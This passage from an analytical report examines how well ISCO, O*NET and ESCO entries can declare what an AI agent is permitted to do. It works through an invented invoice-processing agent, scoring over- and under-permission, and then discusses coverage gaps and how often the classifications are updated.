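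To weight the ratings by employment in 146 countries, the researchers first had to convert them to ISCO. They used a table from IBS, a Polish research institute, documented in *Occupation classifications crosswalks* (2016). Of the 839 US occupation codes in the table, 683 map to a single ISCO unit group, but 24 map to four or more, including one that maps to 17. When a code mapped to several groups, the researchers divided its weight equally among them. This is reasonable for calculating an average, but not for assigning permissions to an agent, because an operator cannot grant a fraction of a permission.

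The bridge was weakest for some of the newest digital jobs. O*NET has separate occupations for blockchain engineers and for penetration testers, who look for security holes by attacking a system with its owner's consent. Neither occupation was in the older US list that the bridge starts from. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño assigned both by hand to two residual ISCO groups, for software developers and for database and network professionals not classified elsewhere. After this translation, a declaration would no longer show whether the agent was allowed to attack computers.

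In world employment, 35.2% of task time was at least partly delegable and 2.5% fully delegable. The 35.2% estimate depends heavily on the model, since Haiku's ratings alone would give 51.4% and Sonnet's 35.3%. As a check, people who had not seen the models' ratings rated 300 of the tasks. They chose the same level as the models' combined rating for 71% of them, though one of the paper's two authors led the group.

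ISCO lists six tasks for accounting associate professionals, and the group received 28 from O*NET. All 28 were at least partly delegable, but the fully delegable ones made up only 35.5% of the group's weight. For the rest, a person would have to do an essential step or review the result. A limit on what an agent may do would need to name that step, but neither an ISCO code nor an O*NET task ID can record it.

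Because O*NET's tasks come from the United States, the researchers repeated the exercise with ESCO. Sonnet rated 8,229 essential skills in 424 unit groups. The researchers left out knowledge entries because knowledge is not an activity that someone can hand over. Across unit groups, the scores from the two sources had a correlation of 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect linear relation. The global estimate was 38.0%, close to the O*NET figure.

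The sources gave less similar results for the difference between rich and poor countries. A country about 2.7 times as rich as another had a delegable share that was higher by an average of 7.23 percentage points with O*NET tasks and 4.66 points with ESCO skills. Agriculture was an obvious possible reason for the discrepancy, because it employs a large share of workers in poor countries and O*NET has only 193 task statements that belong mainly to ISCO's group for skilled farm, forestry and fishery workers.

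But when the researchers used ESCO for that group alone, the difference fell only from 7.23 to 6.92 points, a drop equal to about an eighth of the gap between the two results. Other groups must account for most of the gap, and differences in method may also contribute. The O*NET figure combined two models' ratings and gave more weight to important and frequent tasks, whereas the ESCO figure used one model and weighted all skills equally.

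The correlation of 0.88 is reassuring for ranking occupations, but it compares averages over whole unit groups, and two lists can produce the same average from different actions. For example, a group could get the same score from an O*NET task about reconciling accounts and an ESCO skill about preparing tax forms, but permission to do the first would not give an agent permission to do the second.

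## What does each vocabulary permit when one agent is declared in it?

An operator can compare the vocabularies by declaring the same agent in each one and checking the declarations against a list of actions. The example below uses real classification entries, but the agent, the actions and the limits in euros are invented.

The agent reads supplier invoices, matches them to purchase orders, posts them to the ledger and flags mismatches. It must not release payments or change suppliers' bank details. A purchase order is the company's record of what it agreed to buy and at what price. Posting an invoice means entering it in the accounts as money the company owes.

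### Scoring a declaration

The test list has 20 actions that an agent with access to accounting software might take. The operator intends the agent to take eight of them. A declaration permits an action if the wording of a declared entry covers it, or if the agent could not do a covered action without it. For example, permission to match an invoice with an order includes permission to look up the order.

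Over-permission and under-permission can then be calculated as shares:

- over-permission = admitted actions that the operator did not intend ÷ all admitted actions
- under-permission = intended actions that the declaration does not admit ÷ all intended actions

If a declaration permits ten actions and the operator did not intend three of them, over-permission is 30%. If a declaration leaves out two of the eight actions the operator intended, under-permission is 25%.

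Both figures count every action equally, so releasing a payment counts the same as answering a supplier's email. They also depend on which actions are on the list. Adding ten payroll actions would make any declaration that covers payroll look worse and leave the others unchanged. Comparing declarations is therefore more informative than any single percentage.

### Five declarations

ISCO's closest unit group is 4311, accounting and bookkeeping clerks. O*NET's closest occupation is *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*, and O*NET OnLine lists "Accounts Payable Clerk" among its job titles. The two definitions and some of the tasks are almost identical. Open Risk Manual's copy of the ISCO entry and the O*NET page both include checking figures, postings and documents for "correct entry, mathematical accuracy and proper codes". But O*NET lists 28 tasks, including payroll and tax forms,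 and 20 detailed work activities.

The nearest ESCO skills are harder to find. World Of Taxonomy's *ISCO-08 4311 to ESCO Occupations* counts only two ESCO occupations in group 4311, which Open Risk Manual lists as billing clerk and sales support assistant. Billing clerks issue invoices to customers, according to nestorbot's *billing clerk*, a copy of the ESCO entry on a careers site, but this agent receives invoices from suppliers. ESCO's bookkeeper is closer, because nestorbot's *bookkeeper* says the job includes recording purchases and payments, but it belongs to ISCO group 3313.

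123test's *Profession accounting assistant* reproduces another ESCO occupation with a promising title. The occupation's description is about ticketing accounts, but most of its skills apply to accounting in general. The ESCO declaration uses three of them.

| Declaration | The agent may … |
|---|---|
| ISCO group | do the work of unit group 4311 |
| O*NET occupation | do the work of occupation 43-3031.00 |
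| O*NET tasks | "Match order forms with invoices, and record the necessary information" |
| | "Check figures, postings, and documents for correct entry, mathematical accuracy, and proper codes" |
| | "Code documents according to company procedures" |
| | "Debit, credit, and total accounts on computer spreadsheets and databases, using specialized accounting software" |
| | "Reconcile or note and report discrepancies found in records" |
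| O*NET activities | "Verify accuracy of financial or transactional data" |
| | "Reconcile records of sales or other financial transactions" |
| | "Code data or other information" |
| | "Maintain financial or account records" |
| | "File documents or records" |
| ESCO skills | "Use accounting systems" |
| | "Identify accounting errors" |
| | "Attach accounting certificates to accounting transactions" |

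The ESCO declaration omits the skill "perform account allocation", although the skill's description mentions matching transactions "to the original invoice". Infor's *What is Account Allocation?*, a help page for accounting software, gives the example of matching a customer's payment to the invoice it settles. The invoice agent does its matching before anyone has paid, so declaring this skill would permit a different job.

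None of the other skills these copies list for accounting assistants and billing clerks mentions comparing an invoice with an order. Such an entry would be easy to write. Lightcast's commercial list of skills has one, *Invoice Matching*, which covers comparing invoices with purchase orders and records of goods received.

### The marks

In the next table, a question mark means a reasonable reader could decide either way. The marks for the ISCO group are based only on its definition and listed tasks, and those for the O*NET occupation are based on its definition, tasks and detailed activities.

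| Action | ISCO group | O*NET occupation | O*NET tasks | O*NET activities | ESCO skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Intended** | | | | | |
| 1. Read an emailed invoice | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2. Check the invoice's arithmetic | yes | yes | yes | yes | ? |
| 3. Look up the purchase order | ? | yes | yes | yes | ? |
| 4. Compare the invoice with the order | ? | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 5. Choose a ledger account for each line | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
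| 6. Post the invoice to the ledger | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 7. Attach the invoice to its ledger entry | yes | yes | ? | yes | yes |
| 8. Report a mismatch to a colleague | ? | yes | yes | ? | no |
| **Not intended** | | | | | |
| 9. Release a payment to a supplier | no | yes | no | no | ? |
| 10. Change a supplier's bank details | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| 11. Prepare a payment for someone else to release | no | yes | no | no | ? |
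| 12. Adjust the ledger to remove a mismatch | ? | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 13. Write off a customer's debt | ? | yes | yes | ? | yes |
| 14. Create a purchase order | no | yes | no | no | no |
| 15. Send an invoice to a customer | yes | yes | no | no | ? |
| 16. Process the payroll | no | yes | no | no | no |
| 17. Submit a tax form | no | yes | no | no | no |
| 18. Reconcile a bank statement with the ledger | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
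| 19. Tell a supplier when it will be paid | no | yes | no | no | no |
| 20. Add a new supplier | ? | ? | no | ? | ? |

The question marks give each declaration two scores. A narrow reading treats them as "no" and a wide reading treats them as "yes".

| Declaration | Over-permission, narrow | Over-permission, wide | Under-permission, narrow | Under-permission, wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISCO group | 2 of 7 (29%) | 6 of 14 (43%) | 3 of 8 (38%) | 0 of 8 (0%) |
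| O*NET occupation | 10 of 18 (56%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 0 of 8 (0%) | 0 of 8 (0%) |
| O*NET tasks | 3 of 10 (30%) | 4 of 12 (33%) | 1 of 8 (13%) | 0 of 8 (0%) |
| O*NET activities | 2 of 9 (22%) | 5 of 13 (38%) | 1 of 8 (13%) | 0 of 8 (0%) |
| ESCO skills | 3 of 7 (43%) | 8 of 14 (57%) | 4 of 8 (50%) | 2 of 8 (25%) |

An operator should use the narrow reading to see where the agent might have to stop, and the wide reading to see what it might be permitted to do beyond its intended job. ISCO's group scores better than O*NET's occupation on over-permission, mainly because its entry is shorter. The two describe much the same job, and ISCO's task list contains only examples, so someone who took the list to cover everything that accounts clerks usually do would get a result close to O*NET's.

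### Actions that are hard to mark

Changing a supplier's bank details is one of the two things the agent must not do, but none of the declarations settles whether it may. The O*NET matching task lets the agent "record the necessary information". If an invoice shows a new account number, one reader will consider it necessary because the company needs it to pay, while another will limit the phrase to amounts, dates and order numbers. The detailed activity "Maintain financial or account records" has the same problem, since a supplier's bank details could be part of its account record.

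The task about discrepancies combines two actions that the company wants to treat differently. An agent that notes and reports a mismatch is doing its job, but one that "reconciles" it might adjust the ledger until the numbers match. Dropping the task would not help, because the agent would lose its permission to report mismatches but could still adjust the ledger under the task about debits and credits. Narrow over-permission would rise from 30% to 33%, and under-permission from 13% to 25%.

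Bookkeeping terms often describe the entry in the accounts without the decision behind it. Writing off a debt, for example, is recorded as a debit and a credit. That is fine for a human clerk, who makes the entry after a manager has decided to give up on the money. An agent permitted to record debits and credits could make the same entry without any such decision.

ESCO's descriptions add ambiguities. "Use accounting systems" includes "recording and managing the accounts, obligations, and rights" of the company. An unpaid invoice is an obligation, and paying it is one way to manage it, so a wide reading lets the agent release payments. "Identify accounting errors" involves tracing accounts and "revis[ing]" the accuracy of records. The context suggests that "revise" means "review", but a literal reader could take it as permission to edit.

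The same skill might also not cover a wrong total on a supplier's invoice, because the supplier made the mistake and it has not yet reached the company's accounts. People may fill in these cells differently even if they agree on a rule for marking them.

### Finer labels and omissions

Within O*NET, finer labels reduce over-permission. Replacing the occupation with five of its tasks lowers over-permission from 56% to 30% on the narrow reading, and using five detailed activities instead lowers it to 22%. But each of these declarations may omit one action the agent needs. The task declaration doesn't clearly let the agent attach an invoice to its ledger entry, and the activity declaration doesn't clearly let it report a mismatch.

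The selection mostly removes other parts of a clerk's job, such as payroll, tax forms and purchase orders. It is less effective at removing unwanted versions of work the agent needs to do. The agent has to post to the ledger and compare records, but the entries that allow this also allow it to adjust the ledger and reconcile bank statements.

The operator could replace the task about debits and credits with an even narrower one, "Transfer details from separate journals to general ledgers or data processing sheets". This would no longer allow write-offs, but it wouldn't clearly cover posting an emailed invoice, because an email is not a journal. Narrow over-permission would fall from 30% to 25%, while under-permission would rise from 13% to 25%.

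ESCO has far more skills than ISCO has unit groups, but its declaration does worse on both measures. The number of entries in a vocabulary matters less than whether one of them fits the action. ESCO has no close match for comparing invoices with orders, and its nearest entry for posting covers almost anything an accountant does with software.

An easier option is to declare only the 13 tasks that O*NET OnLine marks as core. By the same rules, this admits all eight intended actions and four unintended ones on the narrow reading, an over-permission of 33%. It excludes payroll, even though payroll's importance score of 93 out of 100 is higher than that of all but one of the core tasks. Payroll must therefore be supplemental because fewer than 67% of respondents counted it as part of their job, not because it is sensitive. If more clerks started doing payroll, it could become a core task, and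 a declaration of "all core tasks" would then permit it.

### Combining labels and adding exclusions

The operator can fill the gap in the task declaration with the detailed activity "File documents or records", which lets the agent attach invoices. Narrow under-permission then falls to zero, and over-permission falls from 30% to 27% because the declaration admits one more intended action. But adding labels can never remove a permitted action. Adding ISCO group 3313, for example, would add a bookkeeper's duty to identify and solve problems, which would make it easier to justify adjusting the ledger.

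Alternatively, the operator could require every action to fall under both a declared task and a declared activity. On the narrow reading, this leaves over-permission at 25% and raises under-permission to 25%. On the wide reading, over-permission is 33%, the same as with the tasks alone. The two lists share most of their unwanted permissions because they use similar bookkeeping terms.

Explicit exclusions work better, as long as they override the permissions. Excluding O*NET's task "Reconcile records of bank transactions" removes action 18 but still lets the agent compare invoices with orders. But the two most important prohibitions have no suitable entry. The O*NET tasks and activities for this occupation don't mention suppliers' bank details, and neither do the ESCO skills in the copied entries. ESCO's "manage corporate bank accounts" is about the company's own accounts.

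ESCO describes its skill "process payments" as accepting money from customers and handling refunds, so excluding it would not forbid the agent to pay suppliers. O*NET's "Execute sales or other financial transactions" does cover paying suppliers, but a strict auditor might also count posting an invoice as executing a transaction. Excluding it could therefore stop the agent from doing its main job.

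The operator therefore has to write these exclusions in its own words. With enough of them, it can rule out all 12 unintended actions on the test list, but this proves little because it wrote the exclusions with the list in front of it. The task about debits and credits also covers actions that are not on the list, such as posting an invoice that has no purchase order, posting the same invoice twice or reversing an old entry. No exclusion written for the list would rule these out.

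### Conditions that the labels lack

Posting an invoice twice is a fault of circumstance, since the operator wants the agent to post it once. To rule it out, the operator must limit how the agent does a permitted action. South and colleagues give the example of an agent that books flights. They want it authorised to buy only from specific booking services, with the credit card stored securely and a spending limit that the system enforces. "Book flights" would be the task label, and the rest would be conditions.

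Descriptions of software for invoice agents already contain such conditions. *Invoice processing*, a community-written instruction file for agents on skills.sh, has the agent flag an invoice if its price differs from the order's by more than a set threshold, 2% by default. Spendesk's *Match invoices to purchase orders* describes an agent skill that can only read the company's data and has the same permissions as the person using it.

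| Condition | Example for the invoice agent | Closest information in the classifications |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Post invoices up to €5,000 | None |
| Counterparty | Deal only with approved suppliers | Kinds of recipient, such as banks |
| System | Write only to the purchase ledger | Kinds of software, such as accounting software |
| Reversibility | Make only entries that staff can reverse before payment | A survey of how serious mistakes are in the whole occupation |
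| Human approval | Ask a manager about larger invoices | A survey of workers' freedom to decide in the whole occupation |

No entry in the three classifications can express these conditions for a particular company. O*NET's task file has no fields for them. The text of a task can mention a kind of system or recipient, but it cannot identify one company's ledger or approved suppliers.

The survey answers are no substitute because they describe the whole occupation. When O*NET asked how serious a mistake would usually be if it were hard to correct, 26% of respondents for this occupation answered "serious" and 32% "not serious at all". These answers don't distinguish a misfiled document from a payment to the wrong account. On freedom to make decisions without supervision, 27% reported a lot and 34% reported limited freedom, but their answers don't show which decisions need approval.

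It is safer for the operator to put the conditions beside an ESCO entry than to write them into it. ESCO allows implementers to change its terms and descriptions but advises against it. If the operator changed an entry and kept its identifier, an outsider who looked up the identifier would find the original wording and misread the permission.

### The repaired declaration

The declaration that works best combines the five O*NET tasks and the filing activity with a limit on each.

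| O*NET entry | Limit |
|---|---|
| Match order forms with invoices … | Invoices from approved suppliers only. The agent may read orders and supplier records but not change them. |
| Check figures, postings, and documents … | Supplier invoices and the agent's own postings only. |
| Code documents … | Lines of supplier invoices only, using existing ledger accounts. |
| Debit, credit, and total accounts … | One new entry in the purchase ledger for each invoice that matches an order, with a price difference of at most 2%. A manager must approve an invoice above €5,000 before the agent posts it. Staff must be able to reverse the entry before payment. |
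| Reconcile or note and report discrepancies … | Note and report only. |
| File documents or records | Attach an invoice to its own ledger entry only. |

The declaration also bars the agent from preparing or releasing payments, adding or changing supplier records, and altering existing ledger entries. These prohibitions and the declaration's limits override the wording of the O*NET entries. The agent may do only what the declaration lists.

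This declaration admits all eight intended actions and none of the others. It also rules out posting an invoice without an order, posting an invoice twice and reversing an old entry, which were not on the test list. Another list might still expose gaps. For instance, a supplier could split a €9,000 purchase into two €4,500 invoices, each with its own order, and avoid the manager's approval.

Most of the protection comes from the limits. Deleting them would return narrow over-permission to 27%, while a reader could still work out nearly everything the agent may do if the operator deleted only the O*NET column. The O*NET entries still help outsiders find and compare declarations, since a bank could search for every agent that may debit and credit accounts. But two companies could cite the same six entries with very different limits, and O*NET has no standard terms for limits that would let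 the bank compare them.

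## Which digital work do the classifications leave out?

The invoice agent was an easy case for O*NET because clerks matched invoices with orders long before software did. Even so, O*NET had no suitable entry for changing a supplier's bank details. An agent that trains other AI models, or splits its work among copies of itself, does things no clerk has done, so its operator may find few suitable terms in O*NET, ESCO or ISCO.

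A classification may lack the words for a piece of digital work for four reasons. The work may be too new. The classification may include it, but describe it too generally to limit what an agent may do. The work may not belong to any occupation, as when someone's agent plans a family holiday. Or it may exist only because agents do it, as when one agent gives part of a task to another. A new edition can add new jobs, but it won't add planning one's own holiday, because that isn't part of any occupation.

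### New work

A benchmark meant to cover every kind of computer work is a useful check because its makers have to notice what the classifications lack. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) built one, Agents' Last Exam, with 1,490 tasks from professional practice, such as simulating how molten plastic fills a mould. The researchers chose which fields to include by starting from the SOC and using O*NET's records to find out what each occupation involves.

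The researchers used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to classify each of the 1,016 entries in O*NET 30.2 as inside or outside the benchmark's scope, based on the entry's tasks, work activities and examples of software. The scope is expert work that people can deliver from a computer and that others can check objectively. After the researchers merged O*NET's subdivisions, 117 SOC codes remained, which they grouped by field, method and product into 51 subdomains. A code that combined separate kinds of work could go into several subdomains.

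They then added a "frontier extension" for digital workflows that researchers and professionals already carry out but that the 2018 SOC lacks. It consists of four new subdomains and seven additions to existing ones, and it draws on technical roadmaps from bodies such as the US National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation. In a talk transcribed in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), Sun and Han mention adding "two frontier fields on the AI side" that the 2018 taxonomy predates. The paper lists four new subdomains, so the other two may lie outside AI, or the speakers may have been simplifying.

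The figure of four subdomains out of 55, or 7%, probably understates the gap for someone writing a deployment bound, because subdomains are very broad. The one for robotics and autonomous systems, for example, includes calibrating sensors, tuning controllers and analysing hazards, so a classification could cover the field and still omit dozens of its tasks. The researchers also added only workflows they considered stable, and excluded work whose results nobody can check objectively. An operator can't leave a task out of a bound for either of these reasons.

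Sun and colleagues supplemented the classifications where a workflow was "absent or under-specified", so some of the additions may cover work that O*NET already mentions, but too loosely.

### What a filter can measure

*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) started with 18,796 O*NET task statements in 923 occupations and kept 2,131 of them, or about 11%, in 287 occupations. Both counts include only tasks that O*NET already lists, so the 11% is not the share of digital work that O*NET covers.

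The researchers wanted to ask workers which tasks they would like an AI agent to take over, so they needed tasks that an agent without a body could do. They gave GPT-4o only the name of each occupation and asked whether it mainly involves using computers. They then asked whether a worker could do each task on a computer. They also dropped tasks without a core or supplemental label, and tasks that workers do once a month or less.

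These criteria remove a good deal of digital work. If the model classified nursing as not mainly a computer job, the filter would remove all of a nurse's record-keeping. The frequency rule would remove closing the books at the end of the year, which an accounting agent might need permission to do. O*NET assigns its labels from workers' ratings, so the rule about labels removes tasks for lack of data. These may include some of the tasks most recently added to the database.

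The table compares this filter with the first stage of the one for Agents' Last Exam.

| | Shao and colleagues | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting list | 18,796 task statements in O*NET 29.2 | 1,016 occupation entries in O*NET 30.2 |
| Judge | GPT-4o, plus O*NET's labels and frequencies | GPT-4o mini |
| Conditions | The job is mainly computer work; a worker can do the task on a computer; the task has a core or supplemental label; workers do it more than monthly | People can produce the main outputs at a computer; the work needs expertise; others can check the result objectively |
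| What remained | 2,131 tasks in 287 occupations | 117 SOC codes |

Part of the difference between 287 and 117 arises because one is a count of O*NET occupations and the other of SOC codes. The rest comes from differences in the conditions and in the models that applied them. An operator can't tell from either number how likely it is to find a term for what its agent does. The extension to Agents' Last Exam is better evidence, because writing it required looking outside the classification.

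### "All other"

A statistical classification must have a place for every job, including jobs that nobody foresaw. The SOC uses residual categories whose titles end in "All Other", and ISCO has groups for occupations "not elsewhere classified". For example, in a manual for employers who report their employees' occupations and wages, the state employment agency WorkForce West Virginia (2024) requires them to use the appropriate "All other" code if none of the detailed occupations describes an employee's duties. A new kind of job therefore has a code as soon as it exists, perhaps years before the classification describes it.

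O*NET's *Office and Administrative Support Workers, All Other* is typical of these categories. Its whole definition is "All office and administrative support workers not listed separately." According to its page, such titles represent occupations with a wide range of characteristics, and O*NET has no data on them. This is sensible, because these workers have little in common except that no other category fits them, and a task list based on a survey of them would describe none of them.

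Some O*NET titles have no task data only because O*NET divides them into narrower occupations that do. For example, it splits "Architectural and Civil Drafters" into architectural drafters and civil drafters, each with its own task list. O*NET has also divided some residual categories in part. "Computer Occupations, All Other" includes penetration testers, who have their own task list, but O*NET describes the occupations it has not yet separated out only as "All computer occupations not listed separately."

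Suppose a company wants an agent to do a new kind of financial analysis, finds no occupation that fits and declares "Financial Specialists, All Other". Metaculus, a forecasting platform that reproduces the SOC definitions, gives a bail bondsman and the executor of an estate as examples of this category. The declaration would also let the agent put up bail for a defendant and distribute a dead person's property. The company couldn't narrow the declaration by choosing individual tasks, because the category has none.

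A category defined by what it excludes is also hard to read as a permission. To find out what "Financial Specialists, All Other" permits, an auditor would have to rule out the work of every other financial occupation. The answer could change without anyone editing the category, because a new occupation elsewhere on the list could take over some of its work. "Managers, All Other", another title on which O*NET collects no data, would be an even looser permission because it could cover almost any kind of authority.

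An agent's bound should therefore never include a residual category by itself. The category lets a statistician count a worker whose job has no name yet, but the operator still has to describe the work.

### Work listed only in general terms

O*NET includes AI research, for example, but does not describe it closely. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, wants to know how much of this research AI systems can already do. Forecasters usually rely on indirect measures, such as the computing power in use or the length of the tasks AI can complete. With a list of everything AI researchers do, they could see which parts of the job these measures miss.

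Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) identifies "Computer and Information Research Scientists" as the O*NET occupation closest to AI R&D. The first of the occupation's 15 tasks is "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". Epoch objects that this doesn't specify what kinds of problem or solution. Nearly everything an AI engineer does involves software, so a researcher could never tell how far AI had taken over the task. The task would also be too vague for an operator to use as a permission, because it would let an agent fix a spreadsheet, design a chip or train a new model.

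The paper makes allowances for O*NET, which was built before language models existed and was meant to describe the whole US economy. The paper's own list, drawn from a review of earlier work and from brainstorming, has over sixty tasks in six categories that follow the stages of a research project at a leading AI company. Each category has inputs and outputs. For the fourth, "Run", the inputs might be a finished benchmark and the software needed to use it, and the output might be a set of results.

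"Run" has three subcategories: monitoring runs, keeping large groups of computers working, and keeping models available to their users. A run here is a long computation that trains or tests a model. Monitoring runs means watching them, catching problems as they arise, and getting a faulty run back on course. The individual tasks are one level below the subcategories.

This is much closer to what an operator needs, because a company could permit an agent to monitor runs without letting it decide which experiments to do. But an operator who declares the whole subcategory permits the agent both to watch a run, which only requires reading its output, and to correct it, which may mean stopping or changing a computation that has already cost a great deal of money.

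Epoch AI also splits tasks for a different purpose than an operator would. It divided a task if AI seemed likely to automate the parts at very different times, and it went into more detail where the work depends on a researcher's taste. An operator would want to divide a task where the consequences of a mistake differ. If AI will soon be able both to notice a faulty run and to delete it, Epoch AI's rule gives no reason to separate the two.

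This much detail takes a lot of work to write and keep up to date. O*NET has an average of about 20 tasks for each of the 923 occupations it describes. If each had 60, the database would contain about 55,000 statements, almost three times as many as now. Epoch's list covers only one kind of work, and its authors still regard it as a first attempt that probably omits some tasks and misdescribes others. An operator could supplement a general classification with a short specialist list like this one in the fields where its agents work.

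### Activities outside any occupation

The classifications describe what people do for a living, so they leave out much of what people might ask an agent to do, such as choosing a school, contesting a parking fine or writing to an old friend. Some of the use of Anthropic's Claude, for example, is personal.

Some of these activities resemble an existing job but are done by the customer. O*NET has an occupation for travel clerks and ticket agents, who sell tickets, but an AI agent acting for a traveller buys them. The occupation's tasks would mention many of the right things, such as fares and timetables, but they describe the seller's role, so an agent limited to them might be allowed to issue a ticket but not to pay for one.

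This gap matters for a bank or phone maker that offers an assistant to the public, because private errands are the purpose of the product. A company with an internal invoice agent can mostly ignore it, because the limits on what the agent may do already exclude private errands unless they are worded too broadly. Permission to write emails, for example, might cover an employee's personal ones.

Online freelance work is different because it is paid and much of it would fit an existing occupation, but researchers do not always classify it by occupation. Sun and colleagues compare their benchmark with the Remote Labor Index, a set of roughly 250 projects from the freelance platform Upwork, and report that the index uses Upwork's own categories. This is probably for convenience, since Upwork already sorts its projects. Clients there also usually buy a finished product, such as a logo or an animation,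 and may not care about the maker's occupation.

Such categories are easy to connect with occupations afterwards. Agents' Last Exam used a language model to help match the index's categories to 14 of its own 55 subdomains. But a category of products would be a poor basis for a permission. If an operator declares that an agent may produce logos, a reader knows what the agent will deliver but not whether it may buy a font, negotiate a price or send the client a contract.

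### Work that only agents do

An AI agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that gives the model its tools and carries out its decisions. According to Sun and colleagues, current harnesses such as Claude Code and Codex have a broadly similar structure. A main loop sends the model its instructions and the latest results, then carries out the action the model selects. The harness can also dispatch sub-agents to do parts of the job. During a long session, it compacts the context by shortening the record of what has happened so the model can still process it.

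In their tests, the researchers had models that can't see images use a sub-agent, a second model with vision, to read screens and click. An invoice agent might likewise pass scanned invoices to a sub-agent. The company would then want to know whether the sub-agent has the same permissions as the main agent, and whether it may start sub-agents of its own.

O*NET's nearest terms for directing sub-agents are about managing people. One of the detailed work activities for software developers is "Assign duties or work schedules to employees". A strict reader would say this doesn't cover sub-agents, because they aren't employees. If a more lenient reader accepted it, they would also have to accept that the agent may schedule employees' work. Neither reading lets the company permit an agent to direct other software but not people.

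A bound may not need a term for compacting context. A job description doesn't tell a clerk how to take notes, and an operator could reasonably treat compaction as part of how the agent works. A bad summary might leave out the instruction that a manager must approve large invoices, but the operator can enforce that limit in the accounting software without needing a permission for summarising. Dispatching sub-agents is harder to treat as internal to the agent, because it determines which systems can reach the company's data.

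Conversely, some human tasks may be pointless for agents. Epoch AI's example is writing a memo that summarises the main findings, which AI systems might not need if they have other ways to communicate. An unneeded permission to write memos would do little harm. It would matter more if future AI systems made progress in ways that don't resemble human research at all, a possibility Epoch AI raises in a footnote. Even a very detailed list of human workflows would then miss most of what they do.

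### The case for broad labels

Despite these gaps, labels taken from human work fit new products quite well. Cai and colleagues found a place in their ontology of work activities for every AI application they classified. The most common activities include "Generate image using computer", "Create content", "Create video" and "Summarize (Information)". Most of these products would have been new to anyone writing task statements twenty years ago, yet "create" and "summarize" describe them well enough. As the number of applications grew between 2016 and 2025, they also spread over more of the hierarchy.

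Complete coverage is less impressive than it sounds, because the top label, "Act", covers anything an application could do, and the labels are the ontology's rather than O*NET's own. A better test is how specific the labels are where the applications end up. More than 35% of the applications fall under 20 activities, about 0.1% of all the activities. One part of the hierarchy contains 222 activities that combine "create" or a synonym with a particular object, such as a budget. Only 99 have any AI applications, and "Create content", one of the vaguest, is among the most popular labels in the whole ontology.

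A broad label can even help with work that only agents do. The ontology's plain activity "Assign" doesn't mention employees, so it could cover an agent giving work to another agent, which O*NET's detailed activity would not. But "Assign" would also cover giving work to staff, so an operator who wanted to allow only sub-agents would have to exclude staff explicitly.

If people in AI wrote their own list instead, they could also leave out work. When Sun and colleagues matched 16 major benchmarks to their 55 subdomains, 13 subdomains had no benchmark. In the talk (transcript published by Snorkel AI), Sun and Han say that earlier benchmarks had missed manufacturing entirely, and that agent benchmarks concentrate on computing and mathematics, which make up about 7% of the US job market. The SOC lacks some of the newest AI work, but it does include manufacturing.

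An operator with a new kind of agent may do best to accept the broad label and put the new details in the limits, as in the repaired declaration for the invoice agent. For example, a shop whose agent makes pictures of its products could declare "Generate image using computer" and add that the agent may use only the shop's own photographs and may not depict real people.

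## How often do the classifications change, and what happens to a bound when they do?

An operator that finds no suitable term for its agent's work could wait for the classification to add one, but a new edition may also change what an existing bound permits. O*NET publishes releases frequently but surveys workers much more slowly, and both the wait and the risk to existing bounds depend on that difference.

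### Releases and surveys

O*NET publishes a release every quarter, with the main one in the third. The other releases rarely change the task lists. According to O*NET's *What's New?* (2026), the December 2025 release updated all 923 occupations on which O*NET collects data. Each got a new list of related occupations, produced by machine learning and reviewed by analysts. The release also included new data on work styles and on the software employers ask for, but its list of changes doesn't mention tasks.

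O*NET's yearly table shows 923 updated occupations for 2025. The table covers many categories of data, and the sources include job advertisements and web research as well as workers. Far fewer occupations get new survey data. For 2020, the table also shows 923, but the schedule in O*NET's *Office of Management and Budget Clearance*, which counts only updates from workers and experts, shows 100.

Task ratings come from these surveys, which covered between 100 and 126 occupations a year from 2007 to 2020. O*NET's *Content Updates Since Release 4.0* lists new task ratings for 80 to 100 occupations in each of the next four main releases. At 100 occupations a year, O*NET needs about nine years to cover all 923.

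Release 31.0 (August 2026) was much larger, updating 208 occupations with data from workers and experts, including task ratings for 205. At that rate, a full round would take about four and a half years, but it is too early to tell whether O*NET can keep it up. The Department of Labor's *Supporting Statement for O*NET Data Collection Program* (2023) describes declining response rates among employers and employees, which the department has tried to offset with larger samples and more use of experts. How much data it collects also depends on each year's budget.

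The Department of Labor's *Modernizing Federal Workforce Information Tools* (2026), a request for public comments published in June, lists O*NET's timeliness and level of detail among the things to improve.

Job advertisements could supply fresher data. Meisenbacher, Nestorov and Norlander (2025), in *Extracting O*NET Features from the NLx Corpus*, searched more than 155 million online advertisements for O*NET tasks and other features, and arranged the results by month from 2015 to 2025. This kind of search can show that employers mention an existing O*NET task more often than before, but it won't reveal a task that O*NET lacks.

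### How a new task gets in

Workers and experts who answer the survey can write in tasks missing from the list. Analysts look for suggestions that several respondents share and decide whether to turn them into a new statement. O*NET publishes the result as an "emerging task" and includes it in the occupation's next survey. It then keeps the task if at least 25% of respondents consider it relevant (Lewis, Gregory and Morris, 2025, *Adding Drone-Specific Tasks to the O*NET Database*).

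In *A Preliminary Analysis of Occupational Task Statements from the O*NET Data Collection*, HumRRO researchers Van Iddekinge, Tsacoumis and Donsbach (2002) recommended a standard procedure for analysing the write-ins. In *Identification of Emerging Tasks in the O*NET System*, Klein, Pontikes and colleagues (2025), also at HumRRO, made the process more efficient by automating some of the review steps.

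The slowest part of adding a suggested task is the wait for the next survey. Workers suggested "Write code for statistical applications" as a task for statistical assistants, and O*NET published it as an emerging task in July 2015. It was still in the emerging task file just before release 31.0, awaiting a survey. A task for workers who repair furnace linings had been waiting since 2007.

These dates also show roughly how old the rest of an occupation's task data is. If O*NET follows its own procedure, an occupation whose emerging task is still pending has not been surveyed since the task's date. The table applies this to four occupations in which people work largely at a computer. For survey researchers, it uses the date in O*NET's task file.

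| Occupation | Date | Evidence | Approximate age in August 2026, before release 31.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey researchers | August 2025 | Date of task statements | 1 year |
| Computer systems analysts | August 2023 | Waiting emerging task | 3 years |
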